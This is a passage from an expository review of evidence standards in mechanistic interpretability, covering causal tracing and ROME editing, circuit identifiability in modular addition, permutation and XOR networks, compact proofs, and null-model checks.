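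Joshi and colleagues found that about half of the claims they examined could be read too strongly. Researchers usually claim that a circuit is a key mediator of a behaviour. In Joshi and colleagues' assessment, the usual evidence shows that ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the prompts tested, with the ablation chosen, which does not single out one location in the network. The evidence for the indirect-object circuit is stronger, because path patching tested individual steps and the repeated-name sentences tested a prediction. Even so, a different set of heads might have passed the same tests.

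Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might respond to a disclosure rule with boilerplate. A list of assumptions is useful only if someone then tries to refute them. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by removing the name movers and finding that the model still worked. They found that their circuit was incomplete by searching for the removals that made its behaviour differ most from the full model's.

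## Locating a fact in a network and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching to find where a network recalls a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They reasoned that this would show where to intervene to make the network answer "Paris" instead, and chose the layer to edit accordingly. Their edits worked, but later research found that the patching results hardly predicted where an edit to a given fact would succeed, even though these results, unlike the match between BERT's heads and a parse, came from interventions.

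### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject and will probably get the answer wrong.
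3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The model then continues from there.

The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the activation's indirect effect,

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

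"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that MLPs in the middle layers recognise the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### From a location to an edit

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test this account. ROME treats one weight matrix $W$ in an MLP as a memory that returns a value $v$ when given a key $k$, so that $Wk = v$. The key represents the subject, and the value encodes facts about the subject. An edit has three steps.

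1. Average the MLP's internal activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over several short texts. This gives the key $k_*$.
2. Search for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP output it at that token. A penalty discourages values that change what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. Change the matrix so that it returns the new value for this key, while disturbing its other memories as little as possible:

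$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \hat{W}k_* = v_*.$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is whatever makes the second equation true.

The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements to insert. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on essentially every edited prompt and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down slightly from 78.1% before editing.

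Meng and colleagues then tried editing at each layer and token in turn. Edits generalised best when made at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

Success on the edited prompt is weak evidence for this, because step 2 searches for whatever value produces "Paris". The fitted directions in the previous section have a similar weakness. The agreement between tracing and editing on the middle layers is better evidence, but it compares averages over many facts. Both averages can peak in those layers even if, for a given fact, a larger tracing effect at some layer doesn't make an edit at that layer more successful.

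### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, on 652 facts from the CounterFact dataset that it already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, from the first to the last, and made a separate edit at each.

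Their main target was the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

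Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads the edit over several layers, and the other two fine-tune either one layer or five. Because tracing might be more relevant to other kinds of edit, they also tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, restoring the answer the model gave under noise, and making the model give the true answer despite the noise. The table shows how much of the variation in edit success a regression explained using the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both.

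| Aim of the edit | Method | Layer | Tracing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| The same, scored on paraphrases | ROME | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Erase the true answer | ROME | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Strengthen the true answer | ROME | 88.0% | 2.0% | 88.0% |
| Give the true answer despite noise | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

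For rewrite scores, tracing added at most 3.2 points. This maximum is in the last row, where the edit most resembles tracing because both use the same noisy prompt.

The 94.7% figure is less informative than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report are about what one would expect if edits scored near 0 at the last layer and near 1 everywhere else. The finding that the choice of layer matters most therefore comes close to meaning only that edits work much worse at the last layer, and there was little other variation for tracing to explain. The MultiBERTs comparison may have had the same problem.

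The paraphrase scores are better evidence against tracing, because the choice of layer leaves most of their variation unexplained and tracing still adds only 2.4 points. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

### What went wrong?

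One possibility is that tracing identified the wrong locations for the facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that rephrasing a prompt about the Eiffel Tower moved the traced layer from 16 to 12 or 20. That is hard to reconcile with the layer being where the model stores the fact, though these are only a few examples. According to *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), edits guided by causal tracing are less robust because they change more of the components that extract a fact for output than of those that look it up.

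Hase and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, because they think tracing correctly shows where activations carry factual information and that where to edit the weights is a separate question. Tracing tests whether an activation contains enough information to bring back the old answer, while editing tests whether a change to the weights can produce a new one, so the same layer need not be best for both.

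It is still unclear why an edit works at a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that the edit overrides the original mechanism, since a strong enough signal from one layer might outweigh what several others add to the residual stream. This is compatible with their view that tracing answers a different question.

We cannot use their data to choose between these explanations, because each predicts little relationship between tracing and edit success. Even Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable predicts little difference among those layers, though it does not explain why ROME can insert a false answer at layer 1 or layer 25.

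### Edits that hide the old fact

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence for overriding in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. To find weights that many different edits rely on, they trained a single mask, a list of positions in the edited weight matrix to set to zero, to undo 3,000 edits. They then applied it to edits of other facts, in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

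The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the edited layer's weights, depending on the model and whether the edit used ROME or MEMIT. On 68–82% of the new edits, the model went back to preferring the original answer. The researchers trained the mask on other facts, so it can't have supplied these answers, and the models must have kept the information.

Edited facts also behave differently from facts learned in training. Before editing, GPT-2 XL assigned the original answer an average probability of 0.045. After a ROME edit, it assigned the false answer 0.87. The edited layer contributed about 35 times as much as normal to the new answer, and attention in later layers amplified that contribution, while later MLPs changed little.

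When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need this mechanism, although the 38% that still succeeded suggest that some work without it.

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) also supports the overriding explanation, because the original answer was still among the model's ten most likely tokens after 46% of edits. This evidence is weaker, since a famous city might stay in the top ten for a question about cities even if the model no longer connects it with the subject.

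None of this shows whether tracing located the facts correctly. ROME adds to the old weights rather than replacing them, so the surviving information could be in the edited layer, other layers, or both.

### Facts with a known location

To check a localisation method, researchers need facts whose location they know independently. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created such facts by training models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into groups, and training on a group's details could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

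The researchers used these models to test unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget particular information. Existing methods often stopped the model from giving the details but mostly missed the weights that stored them, and attacks could bring the details back. When they supplied the correct weights, even a simple method erased the details well and resisted the attacks.

This limits what one can conclude from the earlier result, because Hase and colleagues measured even erasure by the model's output immediately after the edit. Even if the location of an edit matters little for changing an answer, it may matter a great deal for removing the information behind it.

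However, the training determined the correct locations by confining each fact to a chosen set of weights, which ordinary training doesn't do. The experiment also doesn't test causal tracing, because the chosen weights were scattered across almost all the layers, so there was no particular layer for tracing to find. A version that confined each fact to one layer could test causal tracing directly.

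### Does a successful edit confirm a location?

Researchers often treat a successful edit as evidence that they have found the right place in the network. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they used probes to choose the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction at these heads improved the model's answers much more than adding one at random heads.

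Training the best possible edit for each set of heads removed the advantage. Random sets then often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the results of training without restricting the edit to particular heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had scored well on the probe.

The edits were less local than this suggests. Each edit made its change through the selected heads, but its strength could depend on the activations of every head in the layer. An edit at a random head might therefore have used information from other heads. Even so, the experiment shows that a successful edit is poor evidence for a location unless equally well-optimised edits elsewhere fail.

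### Tracing as a rough guide to layers

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, uses it to justify where to edit six models. This can be reasonable if the aim is to find a generally suitable region, and some newer results support it. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects.

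The agreement between tracing effects and editing success varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared them across the layers of two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other, where edits kept working in layers beyond those that tracing identified.

These comparisons resemble the original layer sweep more than the fact-by-fact test, so they don't overturn the finding of Hase and colleagues. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) may help reconcile the two sets of results. It reports that most facts share the same best editing layer. If so, an average over many facts could point to a good layer even when tracing a particular fact adds nothing.

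### From locating to controlling

The same gap appears when researchers steer activations instead of editing weights. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined sign errors in mathematics in five models. In each model, the choice between plus and minus happened in identifiable late layers, along a single direction. Yet the same intervention at those layers worked in 4% to 93% of cases, depending on the model, partly because other components also wrote the sign and later layers could restore it. The direction also represented "minus" rather than "wrong", so finding it did not give a way to correct errors.

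*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) argues that an internal structure's influence depends on the context and on later computation. Linear probes often found directions with little effect on the output. Restricting the probes to directions with more capacity to change the output improved median steering performance by 17% to 118% across models and made concept detection only 3% less accurate.

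Testing a weak intervention first may be more useful still. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to predict the effect of steering a model on a particular fact. Knowing where the model represented the fact added little, but the response to weak steering predicted the effect of stronger steering fairly well (scores of 0.80 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Weak steering is therefore a practical way to choose an intervention, but it reveals little about the mechanism because it is nearly the same experiment as the one it predicts.

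## Small networks whose arithmetic has been decoded

It is hard to tell whether a method has found where GPT-2 XL stores a fact, because nobody knows the location independently. Small networks trained on a single arithmetic task are much easier to check, because researchers can run them on every possible input and know several procedures that would give the right answers. If evidence can single out one explanation of a network, it should do so for these networks.

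### Addition on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$, as when adding hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this for $p = 113$, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They worked out how it found the answer from its weights and activations. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/p$.

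1. The network places each number on a circle, turning $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and $b$ likewise.
2. It combines these into the position of the sum, using $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching identity for the sine.
3. It gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, then adds up the scores from several frequencies.

The score at each frequency is therefore

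$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$.

When $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. With $k = 1$, each step around the circle is about 51.4°, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1. The scores are as follows:

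| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but by only 0.38. For $p = 113$ the lead would be about 0.0015. Adding frequencies helps because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency scores badly at another. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 available frequencies.

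A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. The interventions were more convincing. On this account, the network's answer is computed from ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the already tiny loss. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects recovered 87% of the behaviour with all the MLPs left in place, whereas here the ten directions are enough for the full behaviour and the network fails without them.

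### Progress before the jump

Networks trained on this task soon get every training pair right but do badly on pairs left out of training. Thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) later, they suddenly generalise, a phenomenon known as grokking. In this case, test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

Nanda and colleagues used their account to look for earlier signs of change with two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its logits. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed. A network that has memorised its training pairs should have low excluded loss, because memorised answers don't depend on five particular frequencies.

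Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses barely changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was therefore relying more on the circular method even though its test performance was still poor. Test loss dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. By then the method had largely formed, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was removing the memorised answers that interfered with it.

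Restricted loss is linked much more closely to its target than the indicator for BERT's grammar heads, because it is the target metric itself, computed from the claimed mechanism alone.

The measure is less useful for forecasting, because researchers can calculate it only once they know which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come. Their evidence about what causes the jump is better, since networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation did not grok.

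*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes a further test, which is to restrict the architecture so that the network has less freedom to memorise, for example by forcing it to combine the two inputs without regard to order. If memorisation causes the delay, the restricted network should skip most of it. But changing the architecture can also change which algorithm the network learns, so a shorter delay might have a different cause.

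### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that kind of change in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed at a constant value. Both kinds got every answer right and placed the numbers on circles, so someone who looked only at the embeddings would have concluded that they worked the same way.

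Zhong and colleagues use the name "clock" for the method that Nanda's group described. The clock has to multiply quantities that depend on $a$ by quantities that depend on $b$, and attention makes this possible. A network with constant attention instead used a method they call the "pizza".

It first averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle depends on $a+b$. All pairs with the same answer fall on the same line, so the network only has to determine which pair of opposite "slices" contains the midpoint. Absolute values are enough for this, and the simple units in an MLP can compute them easily. The resulting score is

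$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It doesn't depend on $c$, so the right answer still scores highest, but its margin depends on how far apart the inputs are. With $p=7$ and $k=1$, the pairs (4, 4), (0, 1), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all have the answer 1. The clock gives that answer a score of 1 for every pair, while the pizza gives it 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. Points nearly opposite each other have a midpoint near the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart, so the network needs other frequencies to compensate.

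The two accounts therefore make different predictions about networks with identical accuracy, and Zhong and colleagues tested them.

| Test | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the output's sensitivity to the first input and to the second | 33.4% | 99.4% |
| Variation in the right answer's score that remains among pairs equally far apart (1 = all of it) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
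| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

The clock algorithm generally responds differently to small changes in its two inputs, so the near-perfect symmetry in the second network rules out the clock there. In the second test, distance between the inputs accounts for most of the variation in that network's scores, as expected from the pizza algorithm.

They also isolated each circle in the constant-attention network and compared its logits with the two formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance. The clock formula, which describes the wrong algorithm for this network, still explained about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, a researcher might have taken 75% as good support for the clock and attributed the rest to noise.

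Even a figure of 99% doesn't establish every step of the calculation. Zhong and colleagues show that the extra factor appears whenever a network's calculation begins with a symmetric, linear combination of the two points. They therefore define the pizza algorithm by its pattern of outputs, and the circuits they observed were more complicated than the simplest version they describe.

Most of the networks in "The Clock and the Pizza" fit neither account. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy met the paper's strict standard for circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work. When they varied the strength of attention continuously, the circular networks switched from pizza to clock at a point that depended on the network's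 width. Decoding one network thoroughly is therefore weak evidence about how another network trained on the same sums works.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract description that would cover the different solutions. The distinction between clock and pizza would still hold, because two procedures can carry out the same plan differently. Predicting which pairs a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing which procedure it uses, since only the pizza has trouble with opposite points.

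### Three accounts of multiplying permutations

The numbers in modular addition form a group, a set whose elements can be combined in pairs, with each combination reversible. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, known as $S_5$. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine elements of various groups. They proposed that the networks turn each element $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements:

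$$\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab).$$

Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. The network would then score candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The trace is largest when $c = ab$. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the clock is a special case.

Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in one $S_5$ network's logits. Replacing the logits with this approximation reduced the loss by 70%, and removing the unexplained part left the loss unchanged. Ablations inside the network were also consistent with this explanation.

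Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They found that a neuron's input from each permutation usually took only a few distinct values. Suppose a neuron helps to check whether doing the second permutation and then the first moves an object from place 5 to place 1. It receives one number that depends on where the second permutation moves the object, and another that depends on the place from which the first permutation moves an object to place 1. The two numbers cancel if these places match, which means the object ends up in place 1.

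In one example, the first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the place it leads to, and the second contributes the same numbers with the opposite sign. If both lead to place 2, the total is $2 - 2 = 0$ and the neuron outputs zero. If the second leads to place 4 instead, the total is $2 + 2 = 4$ and the output is positive. The neuron also outputs zero when the total is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify the permutation. The account is named after cosets, and sets of permutations that agree about one place are examples of these.

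Chughtai and colleagues tested their circuit with ablations, and Stander and colleagues later tested theirs with causal experiments. Each circuit passed the tests its own team ran. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about interpretability findings even in a setting this simple.

Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. (This is not the Wu who replied to Makelov.) The matrices do occur in the network, but they only shuffle a finite set of vectors. For the main $S_5$ representation, the set has five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron measures, along a fixed direction, where a permutation sends one of these vectors. Since the vector can land in only five places, the neuron's input can take only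 five values. This produces the pattern Stander and colleagues saw, and the matrices that shuffle the vectors are the ones Chughtai and colleagues saw.

The two earlier accounts therefore described different aspects of the same neurons, and neither was complete. The ablations couldn't show this because each tested only whether a proposed structure mattered, and both structures did. Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by how much each would let them prove about the network's accuracy. I return to this method after a more extreme case of competing explanations.

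### How many explanations fit one network?

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence, judged by fixed standards, leaves only one candidate. Researchers can try to rule out other candidates by making assumptions, such as those behind activation patching, discussed in connection with GPT-2. Without such assumptions, it is usually impossible to count the remaining candidates, but in a small enough network researchers can check them all.

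XOR, or "exclusive or", outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can build it as (A or B) and not (A and B). Another way is (A and not B) or (B and not A). Both versions produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

| A | B | A or B | not (A and B) | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
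| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking inside the network should show which pair of steps it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it in two ways.

One search started from circuits, running every possible subnetwork alone, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were 535.8 ways to label each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, for a total of 45,543 labellings.

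Starting from algorithms, the researchers took the two formulas in the table and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A group passed only if replacing its activations with those from another input changed the output exactly as changing that step in the formula would. They found 159 assignments of neurons to steps with perfect scores, including some for each formula. So even a perfect score on this intervention test, which is stricter than the California swap in Claude, did not identify a single algorithm.

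The figure of 45,543 overstates how many substantially different explanations there are. For one circuit in an example network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings. The first two differ only in the output neuron. If $X$ and $Y$ are the neurons that feed it, the output neuron computes "not $X$" under one labelling and "$Y$ and not $X$" under the other. These differ only when $X$ and $Y$ are both 0. According to the labels the two share, that never happens on ordinary inputs. Forcing both neurons to 0 would distinguish the two labellings, but it would also take the network outside its normal operation.

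Some of the ambiguity is harder to dismiss. In the example network, either of two neurons could equally well be interpreted as "A or B". The two constructions in the table also differ in their intermediate values on ordinary inputs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of ambiguity. With underspecification, the data fit many explanations, and researchers can narrow these down by allowing only simpler ones. With overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms that would each be sufficient, and researchers need more targeted interventions to tell what each contributes. Two interchangeable neurons look like overdetermination, as did GPT-2's backup name movers.

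Ambiguity increased with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments from the algorithm search rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this ambiguity, but only up to four gates.

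Larger networks can't be searched completely, so in one trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues searched only the last few layers. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network must have at least that many. This suggests the problem doesn't disappear with size, although the result covers only circuits and a simple task.

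Méloux and colleagues suggest several possible responses.

- Researchers could accept many explanations, provided each is good enough for prediction and control.
- They could adopt stricter criteria. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, so they favour requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, and to justify whatever it leaves out.
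- They could require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test, as researchers in neuroscience try to do.

They also allow that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Whether an explanation has to be unique is partly a philosophical question, but the answer affects what a researcher can safely do with the explanation. Any of the candidates is enough to predict a network's XOR outputs, but a researcher who plans to disable "A or B" by removing a neuron needs to know whether another neuron would compute it instead.

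### Using an explanation to prove something

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a different way to judge an explanation. They used the explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some percentage. A good explanation should make the proof short and the guaranteed percentage close to the true one.

The worked example above shows how this can go. Suppose someone claims that a network adds modulo 7 using the clock with all three frequencies. An ideal clock scores 3 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one, whatever the inputs, so its lead is always 3.5. If one can also prove that none of the real network's scores differs from the ideal score by more than 1, the real lead must be at least

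$$3.5 - 2 \times 1 = 1.5.$$

The network is then proven right on all 49 pairs without anyone running it on them. If the best provable limit on the difference is 2, the lead could be as low as −0.5, and the argument no longer guarantees correct answers. The network might still be right on every pair, but the explanation doesn't describe it closely enough to prove this.

Running the network on every pair would also prove its accuracy without explaining anything, which is why the length of the proof matters. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is very short but gives no information about the network. An explanation is useful if it allows a better combination of short proof and tight bound than one could get without it.

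Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, across 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

$S_5$ has 14,400 pairs of permutations. In Wu and colleagues' ideal network, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so 120 scores determine how far the right answer leads for every pair. The proof also has to bound how far the real network departs from the ideal one. The complete check ran three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Wu and colleagues couldn't get any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone.

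This is good evidence that their account is more complete, at least for those 45%. For the rest, a weak guarantee could mean that the network does something else, or that the account is right but the method for bounding errors is too crude. The test also doesn't show that an explanation is unique, because two different explanations could both lead to good proofs.

Still, these proofs provide the strongest link to a target among the cases so far. The programs that construct them must give a valid lower bound even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but not invalidate it. The guarantee also covers every input, whereas patching experiments normally cover only a sample.

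### Checking each step

A proof about accuracy concerns the network's final answer. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out four axioms meant to ensure that an explanation also matches the steps in between. The paper treats the explanation as a program with as many steps as the network has components. One function translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates the symbols back. Each axiom must hold on all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

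| | One step at a time | All steps up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| **Do the internal states match?** | Given the network's own previous state, the program's next step gives the same symbols | Run from the start, the program reaches the same symbols as the network |
| **Can the program stand in for the network?** | Replacing one component with its step leaves the output the same | Replacing all components up to that point leaves the output the same |

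The right-hand column matters because small errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the errors fall on different inputs, the whole program could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda's group supplied the kind of evidence in the left-hand column but not the right. Nanda's group checked that the frequencies appeared where they should according to the account, and replaced components separately, but didn't test how the errors combined.

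Testing the conditions takes little compute because a random sample of inputs is enough. If none of 1,000 inputs violates a condition, a standard 95% confidence interval for $\varepsilon$ runs from 0 to about 0.4%. Such a test is weaker than a proof because rare failures could remain, and its result applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to the modular addition network and to a new transformer, whose task was to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)". The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 possible combinations of values. In their account, the first part of the transformer reads the clauses and the second tries the combinations. They report that their explanations of both networks satisfy the conditions.

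The functions that translate activations into symbols can, like a probe, supply the states they are meant to find, which makes a match too easy to get. The replacement conditions provide some protection, because the translated-back activations must also work in the rest of the network. But Palumbo and colleagues consider the four conditions necessary and possibly insufficient, and the conditions don't guarantee that only one program will satisfy them.

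### Do these methods scale?

Compact proofs would be most valuable for large models, where trying every input is impossible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts. The main obstacle that Gross and colleagues identify is that small errors with no pattern accumulate. Suppose a hundred components each depart from the ideal by up to 0.05. If the departures are random, they will mostly cancel, leaving a total of perhaps 0.5. A proof that can't show that they cancel has to allow for a total of 5, which would wipe out the lead of 3.5 in the example. A larger model has more components and so more errors to allow for.

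Checking the axioms on samples avoids this problem, but it requires an explanation written as a complete program for the task, with definite symbols at every stage. Few such explanations exist. Even the account of how GPT-2 chooses between two names would need to explain the MLPs before anyone could test the whole computation this way.

Researchers also have to find the explanation, and recent work on multiplication suggests that this can depend heavily on looking for the right pattern. Networks learn to multiply modulo $p$ as well as to add. But when researchers analysed multiplication using the frequencies that work for addition, the networks seemed to use all of them at once, which made multiplication look like a different and less interpretable process. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these were the wrong frequencies.

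Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply two of them by adding their exponents. Since $3 = 3^1$ and $3^5$ leaves a remainder of 5, the product of 3 and 5 corresponds to $3^6$, which leaves a remainder of 1, as 15 does. If the numbers sit on the circle in order of their exponents, the clock works again. According to the paper, describing the embeddings this way takes only a few frequencies, and the neurons fall into clear groups. The networks looked uninterpretable because researchers had arranged the numbers in the wrong order, and they could not have learned which order to try from a compact proof or a set of axioms.

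## Explanations found in untrained networks

Researchers missed the clock in networks that multiply because they used the wrong frequencies. The opposite mistake is to find a pattern that would have appeared whatever the network had learned. To check for this, researchers can run the same method on a null model, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism. This is usually the same network with random weights. If the method produces much the same explanation there, the original result is poor evidence that the network learned the mechanism.

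### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, they found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was significantly related to the photographs.

The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 500 will pass. This correction solves the problem, but many analyses at the time left it out.

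A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced classifiers' trained weights with random ones and found that some saliency methods still produced plausible-looking maps. If a map mostly traces a bird's outline and looks the same after randomisation, it can't show how the trained network recognised the bird, even if it looks sensible to a person.

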